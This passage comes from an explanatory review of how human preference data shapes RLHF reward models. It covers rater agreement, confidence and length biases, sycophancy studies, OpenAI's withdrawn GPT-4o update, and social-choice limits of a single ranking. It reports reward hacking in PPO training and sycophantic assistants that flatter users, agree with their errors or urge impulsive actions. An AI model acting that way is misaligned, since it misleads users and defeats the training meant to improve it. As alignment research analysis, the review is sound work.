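A developer could leave out disputed pairs if they cause trouble. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using pairs from OpenAI's comparisons of summaries that more than one person had judged. On one pair, all 22 votes went to the same summary, while another split 11 to 11. They made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one that covered the range of agreement in the original data, and one sampled at random.

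The set with a range of agreement produced the most accurate reward model on 1,267 other comparisons, and the set with the lowest agreement clearly produced the worst. Gooding and Mansoor then compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the scores and ratings put the summaries in the same order.

| Training set | Coherence | Consistency with the article | Fluency | Relevance |
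|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor argue that people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, for example because it has bad grammar, so a model trained only on such pairs may learn superficial differences. The results for coherence and relevance fit this explanation. But training on the set with the highest agreement gave the best results for consistency with the article, which is not a superficial quality, and training on the set with a range of agreement gave poor results for it.

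The assistant trained with the range-of-agreement reward model also wrote summaries that shared the most words and phrases with human-written ones. This is a crude measure of quality, and the random sample did nearly as well overall. Averaged over the four expert ratings, the random sample had the highest correlation, at 0.63, compared with 0.57 for both the highest-agreement set and the set with a range. The experiment gives developers good reason not to train mainly on the most disputed pairs, but little reason to prefer a carefully balanced set to a random sample.

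*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorted the comparisons in HH-RLHF into robust, ambiguous and non-robust ones. An assistant did better when its reward model was trained on only the robust comparisons rather than the full dataset. The improvement could come from removing mistakes or from removing minority preferences, because either would raise scores on a test based on the same kind of majority opinion.

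### What noisy labels do to the trained assistant

Label noise seems to clearly harm training when answers are simply right or wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models with rewards for correct answers, but based some of the rewards on wrong labels. It found no safe level of noise, with measurable losses at 20–30% noise. On hard mathematics problems, the models' reasoning became about 30% shorter as noise rose from 0% to 100%. This training has no separate reward model that could average out errors across many comparisons, so the results may not apply to training on helpfulness ratings.

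Fang and colleagues tested how majority preference labels affect an assistant's answers. They trained reward models on MultiPref and used them to pick the best of several answers from a small language model. Separately, they used the reward models to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A larger public reward model then graded the results on 500 prompts.

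Reward models trained on majority labels and on vote shares did about equally well when they only had to pick the best answer. In PPO training, the assistant trained with majority labels soon got worse, while the one trained with vote shares did not get worse as quickly. Fang and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking, in which an assistant learns to give answers that score well without being better.

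The size of the score gaps could explain why the two uses gave different results. Picking the best answer depends only on the order of the scores, so exaggerated gaps don't affect the choice. In training, doubling every gap has the same effect as halving the penalty weight, because the assistant's best response depends on the ratio of the gaps to the penalty weight. Majority labels produce larger gaps, so they may have pushed the assistant further from its starting point than the developer intended. If so, a stronger penalty would prevent some of the damage, but it wouldn't help the people whose votes the majority label discarded. The experiment didn't measure how those people fared, because the model that graded the assistants also gave each answer a single score.

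## Why agreement does not show that raters are right

A reward model could predict its raters' choices perfectly and still train an assistant to give bad answers, because the raters may be choosing the wrong ones. Researchers who study measurement distinguish reliability from validity. Ratings are reliable if raters agree with each other, and with themselves when they judge an answer again. Ratings are valid if they measure what they are supposed to, which here is how much an answer helps the person who asked.

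In an opinion piece for Hindustan Times (2026), the software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer approves the answer because the rules are right. Another rejects it because someone who relied on it would apply too late. If both had checked only the rules, they would have agreed with each other and approved a bad answer.

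Ratings need some reliability to be valid, since people who choose at random pick the better answer only half the time. But a group that agrees more can be right less often. In the earlier example, each rater independently misjudged 17% of answer pairs. Any two raters agreed only 72% of the time, yet the majority of five was right 96% of the time. If all five instead misjudge the same 17% of pairs, they always agree but are right only 83% of the time.

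### How a slight shared preference can outlast a strong one

Suppose raters compare answers that are either technical or simple, and either confident or hesitant. Half the raters strongly prefer technical answers, and the other half prefer simple ones just as strongly. Everyone slightly prefers a confident tone. The table shows how often raters would choose the first answer in each pair if these preferences add up as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

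| Pair | Raters who like technical answers | Raters who dislike them | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical or simple, in the same tone | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Confident or hesitant, equally technical | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Technical and confident, or simple and hesitant | 86% | 27% | 56% |
| Simple and confident, or technical and hesitant | 27% | 86% | 56% |

A developer then fits a reward model to comparisons spread evenly over the six possible pairs of these four answers. The model has one weight for technical depth, which comes out at 0, and one for confidence, which comes out at 0.33. If the assistant starts by giving all four answers equally often, training with a penalty weight of 0.1 raises the share of confident answers from 50% to 97%. The share of technical answers stays at 50%, so every rater still gets an answer at the wrong level half the time, and that answer is now usually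 confident.

Repeating the comparisons wouldn't show the developer that raters can agree and still be wrong. Raters repeat their own choice 68% of the time when the answers differ only in depth, and 52% of the time when they differ only in tone. Training strengthens their preference about tone because they share it, even though they hold it less firmly than their preference about depth.

Depth cancels out completely only if the two groups are equally large and the reward model can't predict from the prompt what kind of answer the user needs. But tone can still matter more when the groups are unequal. If 60% of raters liked technical answers, those answers would win 56% of the comparisons in the same tone, still less than the 60% for confident answers.

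### Confidence

Real raters do seem to favor confident answers, partly because they notice fewer mistakes in them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers check AI models' summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. On AC1, a measure similar to kappa, agreement ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals of reasonable requests. (AC1 is usually higher than kappa when most items get the same label.)

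The researchers then told the models to write either assertively or cautiously, and carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and missed more in assertive answers. So people can agree fairly well about factual errors and still overlook the same ones.

Answers that sounded more assertive got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, perhaps partly because better answers tend to sound more assertive. Answers written under an instruction to be cautious got the lowest scores, but that instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, which would have lowered the scores whatever raters thought of the tone.

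*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested how wording affects trust. Participants read messages from a worker who had just placed a piece in a puzzle, and decided whether to accept the move. They accepted 78.3% of wrong moves after a generic message, 57.1% after a more detailed one, and 36.4% after a hedged one. Hedging also helped them distinguish right moves from wrong ones, so they weren't just more suspicious of every move. A rater who trusts an unhedged mistake will probably also prefer it to a hedged one, though participants in this experiment didn't choose between two answers.

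### Length

Raters want different amounts of detail, but on average they rate longer answers higher. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalyzed 29,347 answers from PRISM. Among answers to the same prompt, each additional standard deviation of length went with a rating 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature they measured, ahead of relevance to the prompt at 3.7 points.

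PRISM participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative. They may have been right, since a longer answer has room for more information, but Chen and colleagues didn't check the facts. Length mattered less to participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations.

In *RSI Arena* (2026), a comparison of ten models, the typical length of a model's answers correlated at 0.78 with its human rating. This may be partly because better models write more. *SocialArena* (2026), however, found almost no preference for length in a test of role-playing, where the longer answer won only 51% of comparisons. Raters there had detailed criteria and had to justify every choice, which may have made length less influential. But the answers were short, and the median difference between winner and loser was three tokens (word fragments), so length had little chance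 to influence them.

Training with a reward model can turn a preference for long answers into longer answers, depending on the prompts. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a model's answers averaged 466 tokens before training, 729 after training on chat prompts, and 400 after training on mathematics prompts with a reward model. Correcting for length and formatting lowered the win rates of models trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points, so some of their apparent improvement came from style.

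A developer can penalize length directly, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can shift training toward other biases. If the assistant can no longer raise its score by writing more, it may raise it by sounding more certain or agreeing with the user.

### Agreement with the user

In AI research, sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for its source in 15,000 of Anthropic's early comparisons. The researchers had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters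 also favored truthful answers, other things being equal.

Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, chose between an answer that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed persuasively. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the reward model scored the agreeing answer higher on 95% of all the misconceptions.

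But agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), and Meta's Community Alignment. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

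| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Raters' overall preference for answers that agree with the user is modest, and much of it concerns claims the user was right about. This weakens the idea that raters generally reward flattery. But Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favored agreement when a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored answers that agreed less.

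Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest that one reason datasets might differ is that people who judge answers to their own prompts may believe a mistake in the prompt, and so prefer an answer that repeats it. This fits Chatbot Arena, whose voters write their own prompts. But the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF also wrote their own prompts, and their gap was much smaller, so this can't be the whole explanation.

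Shapira and colleagues also proved when such a preference passes into the assistant. For a prompt in which the user is wrong, they compare every answer that agrees with every answer that corrects the user, and take the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the one that agrees. If these logarithms average above zero, the reward model gives agreeing answers higher scores on average, and light training makes the assistant agree more often. (The proof assumes unlimited data and preferences that fit the reward model's formula.)

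Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. If they win 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average is negative and light training would reduce agreement. A few corrections that raters strongly prefer can therefore outweigh many slight preferences for agreement.

To test how often public reward models favor agreement with a mistake, researchers added a user's wrong belief to factual questions. The models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than correct ones on about 30–40% of these prompts. Picking the best-scoring answer from a larger selection increased agreement with the mistake on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

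Developers can't attribute all sycophancy to ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, averaged over 14 models. The increase occurred after training, without any new ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of releasing it because it had made the assistant sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated GPT-4o flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

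The update made several changes, including to memory and to how the model used fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

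A new signal can have this effect even if nobody changes the old one. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 2 points above the frank one. If thumbs count for 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.4 points. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. (OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used.)

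Before the launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched it because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block a launch over it even when user tests look good.

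OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separated the thumbs data from the other changes, so the size of the data's effect is unknown. The episode is stronger evidence about testing, because users did approve of the new version and OpenAI still couldn't tell from their approval whether it was good for them.

### A writing tool that improved essays but seemed less helpful

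A Microsoft Research experiment measured both how helpful people found an AI assistant and how well they did with it. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 people in the United States used the assistant to write two workplace briefs, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid work at a client's company.

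For the first brief, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people to a version that made them plan before it wrote a draft. This group had to specify their message, their reader and what they wanted the reader to do, then choose an approach, a structure and points to consider. The other 144 people used an ordinary chat window beside an editable document. Everyone used the ordinary version for the second brief.

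The researchers removed the formatting from the briefs, and an AI judge then scored them on seven criteria, such as argument and feasibility. The planning group scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than the other group on the first brief and 0.21 higher on the second. At those differences, a random member of the planning group would outscore a random member of the other group about 58% of the time on the first brief and about 56% on the second.

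| Measure | Planning version | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Time on the second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Mental load during the first brief (1–10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Recalled the first topic three days later | 64.6% | 45.6% |
| Recalled the second topic three days later | 54.4% | 38.0% |

People who had used the planning version produced better briefs, but they rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. A developer who used these ratings to train assistants or choose between them would remove the planning steps.

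The AI judge's ratings correlated only moderately with people's (0.66). But human ratings of 107 of the briefs showed a larger advantage for the planning group than the judge's ratings did, so the advantage probably isn't an artifact of using an AI judge. The human raters saw the original formatting, which may have influenced them. The results on memory are less certain, because only 159 participants returned for the follow-up and they were tested only on what the briefs had been about.

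Kewenig and colleagues cite other cases in which people misjudge what helps them. Students learn more from lessons that make them work through problems, but feel they learn less. Experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools from early 2025, but believed the tools had sped them up.

### When to ask for a rating

People in the Microsoft experiment rated helpfulness just after the first brief, when they knew how much effort the brief had taken but not how it compared with other people's briefs. Similarly, someone who has just read the egg answer can say whether it is clear, but won't know whether it produces a soft yolk until they have eaten the egg.

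*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people rate an answer differently once they discover what it has led to. It analyzed thumbs ratings of conversations with Claude and found that those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. When the user had actually made a distorted value judgment or acted against their own interests, the share was well below average. But it stayed above average when the user had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Collecting ratings later can therefore capture regret, but will still miss mistakes that users never discover.

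These ratings came from different conversations, so they don't show individual users changing their minds. Collecting later ratings from the same people is also difficult. Only about half of the participants in the Microsoft study came back after three days, even though those who did could win a prize.

A developer could replace the rating with an outcome, such as whether the user who had failed a driving test three times passed the next one. This avoids asking people to judge their own progress, but a test result depends on much more than one answer. If better advice raised the pass rate from 50% to 55%, the developer would need about 1,600 learners in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many requests, such as one for a birthday poem, have no outcome beyond whether someone liked the result.

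An AI judge isn't a reliable substitute for the user either. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared answers that a model had revised with and without seeing the user's feedback. Answers revised without the feedback fixed the problem less often, but AI judges tended to prefer them.

### Whether immediate satisfaction should count

People also want immediate satisfaction from an assistant. Someone who asks for comfort after a bad day may want only a kind reply, and a bedtime story has no later result to judge it by. Effort matters too, and the planning version in the Microsoft experiment took over 11 minutes longer for a modest improvement. A person with a deadline could reasonably call it less helpful. Their low rating could be a valid measure of whether the tool was worth the extra time and effort, though not of how good the brief was.

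This is a good reason to count satisfaction, and to let people switch off planning steps they don't want. It is also a reason for developers to be careful about overruling users for their own good. But users can only approve of what they notice. A user who gives a confident answer a thumbs-up may have liked its tone, but wouldn't necessarily accept a factual error in exchange.

PRISM participants mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value, and Sharma and colleagues found that raters favored truthful answers, all else being equal. When raters who value truth reward a false answer because it sounds confident or agrees with them, they go against their own standard. Someone who thanks a chatbot for explaining a government scheme is satisfied at the time, but would also have wanted to know the deadline that the answer left out.

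## The limits of one ranking for many people

Some disagreements would cause trouble in training even if every rater were careful, consistent and well informed. Suppose three raters rank three answers to the same question:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each answer loses one comparison 2 to 1. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

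No set of scores can represent these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that when the majority's preferences contain no cycle, some set of scores puts the majority's choice ahead in every pair.

For the three raters above, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives every answer the same score. The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters split 67–33 on each. More judgments in the same proportions wouldn't change this. Training the raters wouldn't help either, since none of them has made a mistake.

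The tie also depends on comparing each pair equally often. If the developer compares A with B twice as often as the other pairs, the best-fitting scores are 0.13 for A, 0 for C and −0.13 for B. If an assistant starts by giving the three answers equally often and is trained on these scores with a penalty weight of 0.1, it will give A 75% of the time, although two thirds of the raters prefer C to A.

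### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the problem goes beyond majority voting. It covers every rule that combines people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Any preferences:** The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- **A consistent result:** The rule always produces a ranking, without cycles.
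- **Unanimity:** If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
- **Independence:** The order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third option.
- **No dictator:** No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Deciding each pair by majority vote can give inconsistent results, as the cycle shows. Training on scores always gives a ranking, because numbers have an order, but it does not satisfy independence. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, it ranks answers by Borda count, which is equivalent to ranking them by average win rate. An answer's average win rate depends on which other answers it is compared with.

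A developer can choose a different voting rule, but the theorem will still apply. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training losses that imitate two other rules. One ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win, and the other picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual choices.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply perfectly to language models. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls such results suggestive but not decisive, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a model can write endless answers and keeps changing as developers collect data. The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only people's rankings. A rule that also used how strongly people felt could avoid the theorem's result, but comparisons reveal strength of feeling only indirectly, through how consistently people choose.

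### How an extra answer changes the order

Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. If the developer compares only A and B, A wins 55–45. The table shows the results when C is included.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
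| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

B now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B and the preferences contain no cycle. If A and B are sampled equally often, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a tenth of the sampled answers.

This result has some merit. B is everyone's first or second choice, while 45% of raters put A last, and the comparisons with C reveal this. But B would also overtake A if C were just a copy of B with a typing error, because everyone would prefer B to the copy.

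Near-copies are common because a language model often writes the same answer in many slightly different ways. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a remedy that gives an answer less weight if the sample contains many similar ones. This provably works if raters treat nearly identical answers nearly identically. The typing error breaks that assumption, so B would still rank first even if B and its copy each had half the weight of A.

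Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, looked for this effect in 1,519 survey questions from the American pollster Pew Research Center. They estimated how much different groups valued each possible reply, then varied how often each reply would appear in comparisons. The order by Borda count changed for 306 questions (20%), and the top reply changed for 136 (9%). In half the cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some replies to others was enough.

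One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four replies ranging from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The third reply was the Borda winner, although it was no political group's favorite. The reply with the highest average value was "not at all likely".

The 20% may not carry over to training, because the researchers calculated these comparisons from a statistical model and the replies came from a poll rather than an assistant. The order stayed the same for most questions, but a developer who samples answers from a different model could sometimes learn a different order from the same raters.

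### Reversing a unanimous preference

If a reward model can give each answer any score, training will at least rank one answer above another when every rater prefers it, because the preferred answer also has the higher average win rate. But real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so changing one answer's score changes others too. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that training such a model can reverse a preference that every rater shares.

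They assumed that a score is a weighted sum of fixed features and that the developer knows every rater's full ranking. Their proof covers a broad family of fitting methods, including Bradley-Terry, and uses six answers, each described by two features. The example below follows their construction, with detail and warmth as the features, both measured relative to answer C. For 60% of raters, warmth counts three times as much as detail. The other 40% dislike detail and don't care about warmth.

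| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to 60% | Value to 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| A2 | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| B2 | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers C2 to C. The smaller group prefers it because it has less detail, and the larger group because its extra warmth makes up for the missing detail. But the best fit has a weight of 0.22 for detail and only 0.09 for warmth, so C2 gets the lower score. The weights depend mostly on the twelve of the fifteen pairs whose answers clearly differ. C and C2 are so alike that their comparison has little influence on the fit, even though it is the only one on which all raters agree.

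Majority labels wouldn't solve this, because they record unanimous and narrow preferences in the same way. Ge and colleagues proved that when scores are weighted sums, every rule that uses only the majority's choice in each pair sometimes reverses a unanimous preference. They designed a rule that avoids this by considering only rankings that respect every unanimous preference. Among those rankings, it favors answers that win many majority contests. To use the rule, a developer needs to know the majority's choice in each pair of answers and which preferences are unanimous. A dataset with two answers per prompt can't supply that for a larger set of answers.

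The theorem proves that such reversals can happen but doesn't show that they are common. In the example, the scores of C and C2 differ by only 0.02, so training would barely favor the wrong one. Real reward models can also adjust their features during training, although Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the result to richer models. The theorem seems a weaker practical objection than the effect of an extra answer, which changed the order for a fifth of Pew's questions.

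### How much value comparisons can miss

Gölz and colleagues measure the harm to users by "distortion", which is, in the worst case, the highest average value any assistant could provide divided by the average value the trained assistant provides. Their model assumes that raters waver between similar answers, that each person's value for any answer lies between 0 and 1, that everyone is equally consistent, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons.

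An example with k = 5 shows where the earlier limit of about 2.5 comes from. Suppose 20% of people value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0. The remaining 80% value A at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The first group picks A over another answer 99% of the time. The second group still picks A 38% of the time, because it only slightly prefers the others.

Overall, A wins half its comparisons and the other answers tie with one another, so the developer sees only ties. But A is worth 0.20 on average, and each of the others is worth 0.08.

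Gölz and colleagues also consider a person who would pick a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time. The best possible guarantee is then 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. It means users would get at least 43% of the highest possible average value, but it doesn't show how much they typically lose.

Anonymous comparisons don't give a developer enough information to find the answer with the highest average value. Shirali and colleagues proved that if the developer can divide people into types and have one person of each type judge every pair of answers, the unanimous verdicts are enough to find it.

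Suppose one type of rater picks A over B 90% of the time and another type picks A 40% of the time. Both pick A 36% of the time and both pick B 6% of the time, so when they agree, they favor A by 6 to 1. The natural logarithm of 6, divided by the number of types, is 0.90, which is also the average of the two types' score gaps, 2.20 and −0.41. Pooling all the choices would instead give a gap of 0.62.

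One test used simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on their unanimous verdicts ranked answers by their true average value 93.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for one trained on ordinary anonymous choices.

However, the method wastes a lot of data. If ten types of people each split 60–40 on a pair, all ten would agree only 0.6% of the time. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, no loss that trains the assistant directly on such data can both find the best average and use the disputed verdicts. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type instead.

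### Training without scores

Developers can also avoid scoring individual answers. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a model that reads two answers together and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. Two versions of the assistant are then trained against each other, each to write answers that people would prefer to the other's. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither version can do better by changing its strategy, so no competitor's answers would be preferred more than half the time.

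For the three raters from the beginning, the equilibrium is to give A, B and C a third of the time each. An assistant that always gave A would lose to C two times in three, but nothing beats the even mixture more than half the time. The method avoids an arbitrary winner by giving up Arrow's requirement of a ranking. The mixture spreads disappointment evenly without reducing it, since each rater gets their favorite answer a third of the time and their least favorite a third of the time.

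Adding an answer also distorts the result less. In the 55–45 example, A beats both B and C, so the equilibrium is to give A every time, whether or not C is available. But 45% of people always get the answer they like least, even though B is everyone's first or second choice. By this standard, the result is worse than Borda count's.

Liu and colleagues proved that, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the assistant mixes its answers only if no single answer beats all the others by majority. For example, if 60% of people want the long egg answer and 40% want the short one, the assistant will always give the long one. Liu and colleagues describe the method as a way to preserve minority preferences, which is therefore too generous when a majority agrees.

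Its strongest advantage is a worst-case guarantee that training on scores lacks. Gölz and colleagues proved that its worst-case distortion is the lowest possible, however the developer chooses the pairs to compare.

Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that a simpler version of the competition could be unstable and used a stabilized version to train language models.

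### How often cycles occur

Developers may not need to worry about cycles if they almost never happen. In theory, cycles should become more common as the number of answers grows. When three people rank three answers at random, a cycle appears 1 time in 18. Liu and colleagues proved that with at least three raters and many answers, at least one cycle is almost certain. In their model, each rater draws a ranking at random, and every ranking is possible, though some are likelier than others. Real raters agree more than this model assumes, because some answers are plainly bad.

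Some kinds of disagreement can't produce a cycle. Suppose three answers differ only in length, and each rater has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that ideal. Then no rater ranks the medium answer last, whereas in the cycle every answer is ranked last by some rater. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which suggests that many disagreements are of this kind. But answers often differ in several ways at once, and then cycles are possible.

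Real votes usually have a clear winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) analyzed many sets of rankings, including sports results and rankings of cities. In 86% of the sets, one option beat every other by majority, and in another 8%, one option tied at least one other but lost to none. Only 37% of the sets of city rankings had an option that beat every other. *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (2023) found that only 18 of the 1,079 elections in a database lacked an equivalent group of winners.

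The closest evidence about AI comes from Chatbot Arena. In 33,000 conversations with 20 models, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found a cycle among three small models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat each of the others in a selection of models from the same data.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested the Bradley-Terry formula on 1.8 million Arena votes. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicted, probably because voters focused on the few details that differed. Correcting for such effects barely changed the order of the models, so a single ranking can work well even when the formula behind it is slightly wrong.

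Some cycles that researchers find may be noise. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) points out that small samples and voters' errors can create cycles that don't exist in the whole population. If a different rater judged each of the three pairs among three answers by tossing a coin, the results would form a cycle a quarter of the time. Researchers would have to find cycles clearly more often than that, or use many raters per pair, to show that a group's real preferences were circular.

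Arena's votes also compare models over thousands of different prompts, so they can't show how often preferences form cycles among answers to one prompt. Many preference datasets can't show this either, because they contain only two answers per prompt and a cycle needs at least three. Cycles that affect which answer ranks first are probably uncommon, but none of these studies measured them among answers to the same prompt, where they would matter for training.

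Cycles are rare, but that answers only part of the objection to a single ranking. There was no cycle when the extra answer moved B ahead of A, or when ties hid the most valuable answer.

### Whose preferences should count

Developers also have to decide whose preferences go into the ranking. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a question of collective choice, along with what kind of feedback to collect and how to combine it.

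In deciding whose preferences should count, it seems reasonable to give outsiders a say when an answer could harm them and to leave matters of taste to the user. The assistant is meant to help its users, but if only their preferences count, someone who asks for an email that imitates a bank may be delighted with the result while the people who receive it have no say. Counting the preferences of everyone affected would protect those people, but it would also let strangers influence how long a user's cooking instructions should be.

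Even among users, preferences can be counted by person or by message. Suppose 60% of users want short answers and the other 40% want long ones, but those who want long answers each send three times as many messages. Most users then want short answers, but two thirds of the messages come from people who want long ones. Both counts are correct, and more data wouldn't show which to use.

Researchers also disagree about how to weigh some people's gains against others' losses. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who cares about fairness might prefer the first. Shirali and colleagues argue that comparisons can support only a weighted average, and that giving people unequal weights would need strong justification.

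Their reason is that comparisons show how much more a person values one answer than another, but not where that person's scale begins. Suppose answer X is worth 4 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and answer Y is worth 2 to each. A rule that helps whoever is worse off picks Y. Adding 5 to both of Ben's values changes none of his choices, but the rule then picks X, because Ana is now worse off than Ben. The average favors X by the same amount in both cases.

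This is a good argument against applying such a rule to comparisons alone, but it doesn't show that the average is fair. If Ana chooses more consistently than Ben, the Bradley-Terry formula treats her preferences as stronger and gives them more influence, although she may simply be more decisive. A developer who wants to protect the worst off could also collect information besides comparisons, such as what happens to people who get a bad answer.

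Shirali and colleagues call the choice a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. They also warn against treating a trained assistant's behavior as a statement of what the population wants, even when the developer has estimated the average correctly.

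## Training methods that keep the disagreement

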